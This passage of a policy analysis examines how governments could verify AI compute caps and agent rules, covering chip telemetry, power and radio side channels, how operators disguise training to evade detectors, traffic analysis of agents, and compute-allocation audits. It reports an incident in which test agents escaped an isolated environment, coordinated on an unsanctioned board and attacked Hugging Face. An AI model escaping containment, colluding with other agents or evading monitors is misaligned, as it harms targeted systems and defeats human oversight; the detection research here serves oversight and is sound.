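Aguirre argues that such limits would not need intrusive surveillance. So few companies make the relevant chips that a government could verify the limits with the cooperation of "a handful of large companies". The chips themselves would largely enforce the limits. A chip could hold a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also hold a licence for a certain amount of computation and stop when that ran out, until a regulator renewed it. Installing different software would not remove these limits, because the hardware would check for cryptographic permission,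 much as a phone accepts only approved updates to its operating system. The regulator would receive telemetry, meaning automatic readings of how much the chips compute, but would have no direct access to data or models. Outsiders could inspect the telemetry software to confirm that it collected nothing else.

Telemetry alone would be the least intrusive of the proposals if it worked, but even people who favour compute caps dispute whether it would. Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably defeat such features at present, so their treaty requires inspectors on site. Nobody has shown that the security telemetry depends on would hold against a determined state.

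The speed limit is the part relevant to agents, because a system that computes faster can work through more steps, or run more copies of itself, before anyone has time to react. Limiting its speed would therefore limit how much a very capable agent could do in a day, without anyone having to define an agent or look at a transcript.

The proposed limit is far too high to affect ordinary agents, however. At the working speed assumed earlier, a system could use 250,000 H100s before it reached the cap. The agent in the earlier calculation needs about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so the number of such agents that could run at once within the cap is

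10²⁰ ÷ (3 × 10¹²) ≈ 33 million.

A recent incident suggests how much harm a smaller number of agents could do. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had carried out the attack. If each of the 1,200 had used a hundred times as much computation as the agent in the example, together they would have needed 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about a third of the level at which Aguirre's plan requires a report and less than half a percent of the cap.

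Regulators may also find it hard to tell what counts as one system. Aguirre applies the speed limit to a system of connected neural networks and other software. Agents on separate machines that coordinate by email might count as one system or as many, and a regulator might have to read their messages to decide, which would bring back the content inspection that the cap was meant to avoid.

Aguirre describes computation as a stand-in for capability, which is in turn a stand-in for risk, and writes that the caps are unlikely to prevent disruptive AI unless they are quite low. He does not claim that the caps would deal with agents in general, and for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at once, he relies on strict liability and licensing instead.

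### Machines that check content for inspectors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes an option missing from the proposals so far, which assume that an inspector either sees content or does not. Secured machines would examine the content and tell inspectors only whether it breaks a rule. The paper does not propose a particular rule. It draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to examine how a state could verify almost any rule about the models, data and code used in large-scale AI, even if another state tried to cheat.

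One proposal describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. Three use equipment: security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work.

The layer that uses sensors would work roughly as follows:

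1. The operator of a data centre declares which models, data and code its chips have been running.
2. A small group of computers that both sides have secured reruns parts of the declared work and checks that the results match.
3. Power readings give an estimate of how much the chips have computed in total. If the declared work adds up to much less, the operator has left something out.
4. The secured computers test the declared models and data against the rule.

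This complicates the intrusiveness scale. The material may include users' prompts and the model's answers, which belong on the fourth step, but people don't necessarily read them. Baker and colleagues mention a rule that would require companies to filter certain inputs and check outputs. A company running a large fleet of agents might use the same method to prove that its agents had stayed within a permitted level of autonomy. Somebody would first have to write a test for autonomy that a machine could apply to the records, and the records would have to cover actions that a scaffold took on other computers.

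The equipment is not ready either. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the layers based on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

The method covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Baker and colleagues leave out smaller ones because verifying them would take more precise methods and could mean intruding on small computing clusters and even consumer hardware. Checks based on samples and estimates may not be able to distinguish a small violation from a measurement error. Baker and colleagues suggest that this exclusion could be seen as an advantage, since it limits how far a government can overreach.

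They also acknowledge that their design has a weakness, because a frontier model may not have to run on a large scale to be dangerous. They think two of the six layers might still help. Developers could encrypt a model's weights so that it runs only on chips with built-in monitoring or chips on a tapped network, which would reveal every use of the model. This could not work for a model whose weights are already public. The other layers would be little use against a small deployment, such as an agent on a handful of chips, because it involves few potential whistleblowers and its power consumption falls within the sensors' margin of error.

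### How lawmakers have approached agents

Limits on autonomy itself are at an earlier stage. Boddy and Joseph's ceilings on agency, for instance, still need testing on real agents. Lawmakers have begun to regulate agents without capping their agency.

US Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. He cited the attack when he presented the bill, but the bill is mainly about consumer protection. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026), published three weeks earlier, gives its purpose as promoting competition and making it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that users could appoint an agent to act for them on large platforms, for example to shop or change account settings. The bill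 would help agents gain access to more services.

The draft involves some monitoring, mostly of identity. According to 商傳媒's *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the Federal Trade Commission would set security and identity standards and certify independent bodies to vet the companies that provide agents. Each agent would have to be linked to its operator's identity and have controls that let the operator grant or withdraw permission to act. This corresponds to the third step of the scale, account identity, plus an inspection of the product.

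Other provisions would make closer monitoring harder. Biometric Update's *US senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* reports that, under the draft, an agent could not collect, use or share a consumer's data beyond what its service reasonably requires, and the consumer could not waive this protection. A regulator enforcing a limit on autonomy would want detailed records of what each agent did, so a law that also protected users in this way would have to make an exception for those records.

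The EU AI Act covers most agents, but its strictest rules depend on what a system is for. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that an agent counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or its intended use falls into one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that can only book travel would fall outside this category whether or not it asks before paying. Draft guidelines from May 2026 are stricter for general-purpose agents, which count as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its documents. Under these guidelines, a disclaimer alone is not enough if those uses are foreseeable.

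Under the act, authorities can demand full access to the documents and datasets of high-risk systems, and to source code under certain conditions. They can also enter business premises unannounced and obtain products to take apart. Organisations that use such a system, which the act calls deployers, must monitor it and keep logs. These powers and duties reach the fourth step of the scale, but authorities examine the material in particular cases rather than continuously.

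The act's rules on human control regulate autonomy lightly, which limits what an authority can verify. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them. As Gardhouse and colleagues read the act, deployers do not have to put the provider's oversight measures into practice, but they must assign competent people to oversight and suspend the system if a risk arises. An authority can check the design by examining the product, as it could under a ban on developers, but it cannot learn from the product whether anyone at the deployer is actually watching the system.

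Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that occasional checks are not enough for regulators to oversee agents, whose risks change with the tools and permissions deployers give them. They suggest pooling information that companies already have to report and making more use of contract law, tort law and financial regulation, but they do not conclude that governments should watch all users.

The EU has postponed its high-risk AI rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so there will be no record of how the rules work for some time. The EU's AI Office may also be short of staff. It had about 125 employees in late 2025 for all its tasks, and agents are only a small part of its work.

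| Rule or design | Who is regulated | What inspectors see |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: no training above 10²⁴ FLOP | States, and through them developers and owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Chips and workloads; all code and data for runs above 10²² FLOP |
| Keep the Future Human: caps of 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s | A handful of large companies | Amounts and rates of computation |
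| Baker and colleagues: checks for any rule on large-scale AI | Users of thousands of chips over months | Results of confidential tests on models, data and code |
| AI AGENT Act draft: duties for consumer agents | Agent providers and large platforms | Operators' identity links and providers' security, through certified bodies |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Documents, datasets and, under conditions, source code |

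The table shows that a compute cap can involve more than counting chips, and can be more intrusive than rules on agents. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, a start-up would have to open its code and data to inspection before training a small model, whereas the provider of a high-risk agent in the EU would normally assess its own compliance and show its files on request. But the EU rules do not ban autonomy, so authorities do not have to find people who are hiding it.

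The best support for the claim is that the designers of compute rules chose to leave out small-scale computing. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable in any case. Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale use partly for the same reason. A ban that applied to everyone who runs an agent would have to cover those computers or leave people able to use them to break it.

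## Experiments on detecting training runs from outside

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies on measuring power, heat and network traffic to show what a data centre's chips are doing. Until mid-2026 there was little evidence that such measurements work when the operator tries to conceal that activity. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion, and that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Four studies published between June and November supply the first figures.

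*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists three things that an authority might verify about the work on a chip. Compute accounting measures how much the chip has computed. Workload classification distinguishes AI from other computing, and training from the use of a finished model. Detailed workload verification checks the content of the work, such as whether the training data included material on building weapons. A compute cap mainly needs accounting and classification. An agent ban would need to verify how autonomously a finished model is working, which none of the three covers.

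### Why training has a rhythm

A model learns in repeated steps. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes three phases in each step. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how each weight contributed to the errors. The optimiser update then changes the weights. This update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, which takes less power than calculating, so it leaves a brief dip in the chip's current. Inference consists only of forward passes, so it has no optimiser update.

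In a large training run, many chips work on the same step. They draw high power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and none can continue until the slowest has finished. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) is based on measurements in which this cycle repeats about once a second and power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. Training a large model therefore makes a data centre's power draw rise and fall regularly, whereas answering users' requests produces no such steady pattern, because requests join and leave the queue of work all the time.

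The pulse is much weaker on a single chip, which has no others to wait for. On one Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a ripple of a few watts in a power draw of about 370 watts. Experiments on one chip therefore have to rely on other traces, such as the dip in power during the update, and their results do not carry over directly to a building full of chips.

### Measuring a single chip

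Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second on nine models of chip, ranging from a laptop chip to the most powerful data-centre chips. They ran 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others (16 according to one of the paper's tables), such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of the training and flagged about 3% of the other work as training. It also did well on types of chip that were not in its training data, so an authority might not need a new classifier for each generation.

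The readings contain no code, data or weights, but they come from software that the operator controls. This is not a problem when a cloud company checks a customer, because the customer does not control the underlying machine. But when an authority checks the cloud company, the company could forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the chips have built-in protection against forgery.

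O'Gara and colleagues use the term hardware-enabled mechanisms for policy tools built into the hardware. The one that could protect measurements works as follows:

1. Each chip creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and gives the authority the public one.
2. A protected part of the chip takes the measurements.
3. The chip uses the private key to sign them.
4. The authority checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the figures.

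Some recent chips contain parts of such a system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet work for jobs that span several chips, so it could not be used for any large training run. The paper cites an estimate that full on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

The authority could instead use its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models, during training and inference, and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy when tested on models excluded from its training data. This method does not depend on the operator's honesty, but somebody has to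 enter the building to attach the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp think the authority would probably need to monitor the site continuously.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe on one H200. The monitor learns what the operator's declared work looks like and flags anything else, rather than learning to recognise training. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the authority needs temporary access to the operator's own chips to record a reference. If the reference omits some of the permitted work, the alarm may sound almost constantly. If it is not an honest record, the monitor can miss training without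 any sign that something is wrong.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for a single chip, but at that rate separate monitors on 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An authority could ignore an alarm unless the monitors on many chips raised it together, as they should in a large training run, but an experiment on one chip cannot test that rule. False alarms also affect privacy, because an authority that cannot explain an alarm from the measurements will next ask what the chip was running.

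A probe that samples the current ten million times a second might record more than an inspector should have. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text. Their classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so a probe that samples far less often would probably be enough.

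### Measuring a whole site

It would be far easier to put one meter where the power enters the building. It takes perhaps ten readings a second and measures all the chips together. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated a data centre with one dominant job, either training or inference, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background.

The rhythm of a real run drifts, because a hot or faulty chip slows down every step, and a detector tuned to one frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a drifting tone:

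1. Cut a five-minute recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how far every frequency stands out from the typical level.
3. Find the path from frame to frame, with one frequency in each, that has the highest score.
4. Report training if that score exceeds a threshold.

The score of a path is

V = (1/N) × [Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|],

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the frequency that the path takes in frame j, and L is how far that frequency stands out. The second sum is a penalty for changing frequency, with λ setting its size. Training scores highly because one strong tone moves slowly. Inference produces scattered peaks, and a path that jumps between them loses in penalties what it gains in strength.

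Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without the large training run would cause a false alarm. The detector then found at least 96% of undisguised runs, close to the best that any detector could do on the simulated data. A meter that took two readings a second was enough, but at one reading a second the detection rate fell to 33%.

With a check every five minutes, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about three false alarms a day at a compliant site. The researchers therefore also combined each day's recordings into a single classification, which had a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

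These figures are predictions, because nobody has yet tried the detector on a real data centre. The simulated training is based on published measurements. The simulated inference comes from the researchers' own model, which they have not checked against measured power, and real inference may be more regular. They warn that bulk jobs, such as running a model through a long series of tests, could produce a power cycle like that of training, as could the power controls of some chips. The authority could not distinguish such a job from a forbidden training run by metering alone, so it would have to learn enough about the site's normal business to rule out forbidden training.

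A compute cap also limits the size of a training run, but the detector shows only that training is happening. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that estimating a run's size would require measuring total energy, which gives only a loose bound on computation when an operator is trying to deceive. The detector is most useful at a site whose operator has declared that it does no training. Where smaller runs are allowed, inspectors would also need another method, such as the reruns of declared work that Baker and colleagues propose.

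### How well operators can hide training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari tried to defeat their own classifier and then improved it. The final version detected an average of 95.2% of training when they disguised it in ways the classifier had not seen. In the hardest cases, where the evader knew how the classifier worked, it detected between 43% and 87%. Training spread over several chips in one machine was harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it.

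Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of disguised training. They detected at least 99% of the training disguised by three of their four methods. For the fourth method, they detected between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% after adding a rule aimed at that method. They wrote the rule after seeing the disguise, so the improvement is less reassuring than it looks. However, disguising the training reduced its speed by between 28% and 69%.

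In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the most effective way of disguising a training run evaded the detector in 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the detector caught 87% of these runs. Watching for longer might not catch the rest, because in about an eighth of the runs the evidence did not build up over time. This disguise required 93% more compute to train an equally good model. Another required 267% more, and within six hours the detector had caught every run that used it.

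If the 93% penalty applied to the month-long run on 1,000 chips from the earlier example, the run would take 56 days instead of 29. To finish in about 29 days, the operator could use nearly twice as many chips, but the larger cluster would be easier to find. The researchers measured the penalty on a model with only 30 million weights, though, and it may be quite different for a large one.

In all of these studies, the people who built the detector also devised the attempts to evade it. A government with a secret programme would have more time and money, and more to lose. Even so, the results support the part of the claim about compute caps. Physical measurements can reveal training on a chip without exposing code or data, and they can probably do the same for a large run in a building. These measurements require access to the site.

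### Whether agents leave a physical trace

All these experiments treat inference as permitted work, regardless of who or what sends the requests. Enforcing a ban on agents would require measurements that distinguish agents from ordinary inference. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested whether physical signals can do this, though some recent work offers possible starting points for a test.

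Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the power of a two-chip server while an agent worked through 50 programming tasks. The chips drew about 800 watts while the model generated text and about 150 watts while the agent ran its tools. They drew 662 to 802 watts while handling a steady stream of ordinary requests. An agent with a server to itself therefore leaves an uneven power trace, but so might a person chatting with a private model and pausing to read each answer. Commercial providers also combine many customers' requests on the same chips, which would fill the periods of low power. Luo and colleagues were studying energy use and did not try to build a detector.

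*AgentPerfBench* (2026) also found that, on the same model and chips, requests from a coding agent required 46 times as many operations per byte fetched from memory as chat requests did. The main reason is that agents send very long inputs, such as the record of the task so far, but so does a lawyer who pastes in a 300-page contract.

Kimpson's monitor would probably accept an AI agent as permitted work. Its reference for permitted work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. A chip serving an agent does the same three things in a different pattern, but the monitor assesses only five seconds of activity at a time.

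*ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a physical test of agents. It uses radio receivers near the computer on which an agent acts to pick up faint emissions from the processor and memory, and checks them for signs that an attacker has hijacked the agent and made it run extra tasks. In the main test, it detected every attack and raised false alarms in 1.16% of cases. With a pair of radio frequencies that Gan and colleagues consider more defensible, it detected 90.3% of attacks. The method compares what the computer does with what the agent was supposed to do, and they did not test whether it could tell an agent from a person at the keyboard. To use it against private users, an authority would need a receiver near every computer, which belongs on the fifth step of the intrusiveness scale.

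Network traffic looks more promising, since internet providers can observe it from a distance. Encryption conceals what a message contains but not its size or timing. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used size and timing to tell five kinds of agent behaviour apart with 94.1% accuracy. They also found that a text-only conversation produces more even traffic than an agent using tools, so an observer might be able to tell the two apart. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, identified with up to 90.7% accuracy which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on. They did this in a laboratory, where the observer knew the ten kinds in advance, and did not test whether traffic distinguishes agents from chatbots.

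Both groups rightly present their findings as a threat to privacy. Zhang and colleagues guessed people's occupations from the agents they prefer. For 49 real users, the correct one of 12 occupational groups was among the three best guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find agents that their staff use without permission, cites an experiment in which researchers reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' responses from encrypted traffic and inferred the topic of 53%. Such monitoring would look like the third step of the scale, which covers accounts and volumes, but it could reveal much of what belongs on the fourth.

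Even a perfect agent detector would not be enough to enforce a limit on autonomy. A power meter or radio receiver probably would not show whether the agent in the Lisbon example had permission to pay without asking.

Physical signals might still be able to identify agents. The first systematic test of hidden training appeared only in June 2026, and researchers could use the same equipment to run similar experiments on agents. For now, though, a government that banned agents could not rely on a method comparable to those for training.

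### When training and inference blur

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, both because of where dangerous capabilities come from and because of what sensors can detect.

Developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer. For example, a model might write 100 answers to a question and submit the best one. This takes about 100 times as much inference and changes none of the weights. A detector would correctly show no training, and the cap would not apply, even if the extra computation had made the model dangerous. Fine-tuning raises a similar difficulty because it takes little compute and is so common that regulators could hardly track it all.

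*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that the physical signals of training and inference could also become more alike as the two workloads converge in design. Reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a model after pre-training, already mixes them. The model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is inference, and the developer then updates its weights based on the results. Some inference also now runs in large, regular batches, and its power use could resemble that of training.

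Rahman and Tajdari give a reason to think that the physical difference will not disappear entirely. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as only processing it. An operator can shift this energy use around but cannot avoid it without giving up the weight updates. However, a meter measures only how much energy the chips used. An authority would also need to know how much text they processed, and would have to get that figure from the operator or the usage logs.

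The more serious question for a compute cap is therefore where dangerous capabilities come from. If they come to depend mainly on inference, governments would have to limit inference as well. Inspectors could enforce a limit on total inference, like Aguirre's, without reading its content. But if a rule allowed some uses and forbade others, they would have to find out how models were being used, as they would under an agent ban.

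## How a compute cap can come to need closer inspection

A compute cap would weaken over time even if dangerous capabilities came only from training, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. They do this by improving the network's design, the method for adjusting its weights, and the data. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, to maintain the same assurance, inspectors would have to watch clusters a third the size of the previous year's.

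### How quickly a fixed limit wears out

The draft treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. At the working speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s running for a year perform

16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is a fifth of the limit. The run would still be illegal without approval, because it exceeds the treaty's lower threshold, but no inspector would be watching the chips. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the methods available after t years will let this run match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today, where

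rᵗ = 5, so t = ln 5 ÷ ln r.

At threefold progress, t is about 18 months. The table gives the same calculation for faster progress and for a single chip.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 16 H100s running for a year | One H100 running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 18 months | 4 years |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 23 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 13 months |

To keep today's level of protection at threefold annual progress, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to five chips after a year and to one after two and a half years. Inspectors would have many more owners to monitor, though they would not necessarily look more closely at each one. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics chip could train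 a catastrophically dangerous model.

Threefold a year is at the low end of published estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three figures equivalent to a three- to fourfold fall each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work. For each level of capability, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, then averages the slopes using subjective weights.

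Such calculations are very sensitive to a few unusual models. A fivefold saving in one month, extrapolated over a year, becomes a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that its own method of checking could produce that figure if applied carelessly.

The 60-fold estimate may also overstate how fast a cap would wear out. It measures how quickly later models match a capability that others have already reached, and some may do so through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of China's progress to distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. Under a worldwide cap, developers would have no new, stronger models to copy.

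More generally, a cap may slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the measured progress may be a consequence of growing compute. Some methods save a larger share of the computation in larger runs, so efficiency appeared to improve as developers' compute budgets grew about fourfold a year, even where nobody had discovered anything new. Someone training in secret on 16 chips would benefit less from those methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models another link, in which researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In this model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, though the paper acknowledges that the assumption behind this is contestable.

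*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two large language models and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, which suggests that a cap would hinder some research. But the analysis also suggests that compute caps alone would be unlikely to slow innovation much. The 18 months in the example could therefore be five months or several years, and a government would struggle to know which in advance.

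### Watching researchers as well as chips

Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms to keep the cap effective. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but think that without them AI would keep improving even if compute stood still. They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another such discovery, or a different approach to AI that needed far less compute from the start, could undermine the treaty with little warning.

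An authority then has to monitor research as well as chips. A chip has a physical location and often a serial number, whereas a better training method may exist only in a page of notes or a researcher's memory. Scher and colleagues therefore propose interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in the code of a medium-sized training run would also have reason to suspect forbidden research.

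The drafters say they want non-invasive measures, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. The estimate is more persuasive than the stated aim. To find out whether a scientist has worked on a forbidden topic, an interviewer has to ask about unpublished ideas, side projects and colleagues, and intelligence agencies may investigate the same things without interviewing the scientist. Monitoring these researchers would therefore reach the top step of the intrusiveness scale, which covers private conduct.

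The small group of people able to do forbidden research may grow if AI takes over more of the skilled work. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI research had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%, because the company would also have had good reason to give its more productive researchers more compute for experiments. Tadepalli's correction also suggests a less intrusive remedy, since limiting compute for experiments would slow research without anyone having to question the researchers.

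Epoch AI suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data. If so, a ban on research into algorithms would miss much of it, and an authority that wanted to cover it would also have to watch the people who collect, write and filter data.

Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse powers to track researchers and monitor training. They answer that the race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of abuse of power, because it might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison may justify the surveillance, but it does not make it less intrusive for the researchers.

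### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also evade a cap by splitting one large training run across many small sites. In distributed training, groups of chips in different places exchange weight updates over slower links than those within a building.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that small or medium-sized sites, with 5,000 chips each for example, could together carry out a large training run. Splitting a run this way is inconvenient, so developers have little reason to do it while large runs are legal, but someone hiding a forbidden run does have a reason. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor even relatively small data centres. The 5,000-chip figure is an illustration from November 2024, not a measured limit.

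The groups could be much smaller under Scher and colleagues' treaty. The month-long run in the earlier example, which reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, needs 1,000 H100s, or 63 groups of 16, each small enough to escape monitoring. If slow connections wasted half the computation, the developer would need 125 groups, which would cost about $63 million at 2025 prices. After two years of threefold annual progress, an equally capable model would need about 111 chips. That would take seven groups with no waste, or 14 if half the computation were wasted.

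Counting the chips at any one of these sites would reveal nothing wrong, so the authority would have to find out which sites were working together. At the sites it knows about, it could use slow cables, as under Scher and colleagues' treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests slowing only the connection between a group of chips and the outside, so that the chips in a group of, say, 128 could still communicate quickly with each other. Inspectors would need to enter the building and keep checking the cables.

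Distributed training therefore mainly increases the number of places inspectors must visit. Slow cables don't help with hidden sites, and they become less reliable as a safeguard as developers learn to train with less communication.

### Limits on what companies use compute for

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Several later proposals would limit how much of its compute a company may use to make AI more capable, rather than the size of any single training run. The think tank IFP would encourage companies to shift resources away from automated AI research only if that research passed a threshold of severe risk.

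Lifland and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out four options in August:

- In a temporary pause, companies would stop improving their best models. They might have to spend all their compute on serving customers.
- Under minimum allocations, companies might have to spend 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, with the code and results of that research made public.
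- Under a delay, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
- Under a risk limit, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work. The government might allow at most a 1% existential risk per month.

The delay would require auditors to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. An agent ban poses much the same problem, because it also allows some uses of a model and forbids others. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could make this judgement with some practice.

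Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing proposal short of switching off the chips needs companies to report regularly how they use their compute and outside auditors to verify those reports. Otherwise a company could comply on the chips that auditors see and do forbidden work on others.

### What companies would record and auditors would check

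*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes such a system in four steps. First, the company logs every job that runs on its chips, including the type of chip, the time used, and other details that depend on the type of work.

| Type of work | Other details in the log | Transcript included? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets; links to the agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents it starts | Not listed |
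| Serving customers | Customer's account key, model, number of tokens, whether the data feeds into training | Yes, except under zero data retention |
| Internal use of models | Account key, model, number of tokens, whether the data feeds into training, links to AI research jobs launched | Yes, except under zero data retention |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, links to the work it monitors | Yes, unless its input is under zero data retention |

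In the second step, the company converts the time used on different chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and employees then sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. Capabilities research includes anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Examples are training better models, experimenting with algorithms, generating or filtering data, and any internal use of models for these purposes. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define the category crisply and that many cases are borderline. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle.

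The third step is a public report, perhaps every two weeks. It gives the share of compute that went to each purpose, explains the method, and lists discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities research, chosen at random and weighted by the compute they used. If a disguised capabilities project used 10% of that compute, 30 independent picks would miss it about 4% of the time. If it used 1%, they would miss it about 74% of the time. Even when the sample includes such a project, somebody has to recognise it from its description.

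In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the report. Lifland divides this task into checking that the compute the auditor can see went where the company says it did, and checking that the company is not using any other compute. The chip counts and power measurements from the earlier experiments could help with the second check, but the first depends on the company's records.

Dean and Larsen do not consider the basic procedure robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure, though this figure is an estimate, not the result of a trial audit. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company limited to using 15% of its compute for capabilities research could actually use 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

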